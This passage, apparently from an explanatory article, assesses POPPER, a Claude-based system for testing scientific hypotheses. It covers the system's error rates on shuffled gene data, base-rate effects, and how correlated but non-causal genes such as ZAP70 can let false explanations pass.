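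Huang and colleagues tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on data whose columns they had shuffled to remove any real relationships. The system accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses tested on this data, depending on the dataset, and 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses tested on the original data. Without the relevance check, it accepted 34% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. Nine specialists who did the same task had similar error rates but took almost ten times as long.

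The share of accepted hypotheses that are true depends on the share of proposed hypotheses that are true. At the interleukin-2 rates (58% of true hypotheses accepted and 8.2% of false ones), if one proposed hypothesis in ten were true, about 44% of the accepted ones would be true.

The guarantee also assumes that whenever the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of each individual test is true as well. The ZAP70 example may violate this assumption. Two genes that are both active mainly in immune cells will correlate across tissues whether or not one regulates the other, so the second test can produce a low p-value even if ZAP70 has no role in producing interleukin-2. Shuffling the columns destroys both causal and non-causal associations, so the measured error rates don't show how often the non-causal ones mislead the system. Huang and colleagues attributed 17% of the failures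 they examined to tests that didn't follow from the hypothesis in the required way.

POPPER protects against chance, but a rival explanation that predicts the same data can still pass, as the long-car rule did. A biologist would separate regulation from shared activity by altering ZAP70 in immune cells and measuring interleukin-2, because the two explanations predict different results. Huang and colleagues took their list of true hypotheses from an experiment of this kind, a genome-wide screen using the gene-editing tool CRISPR.
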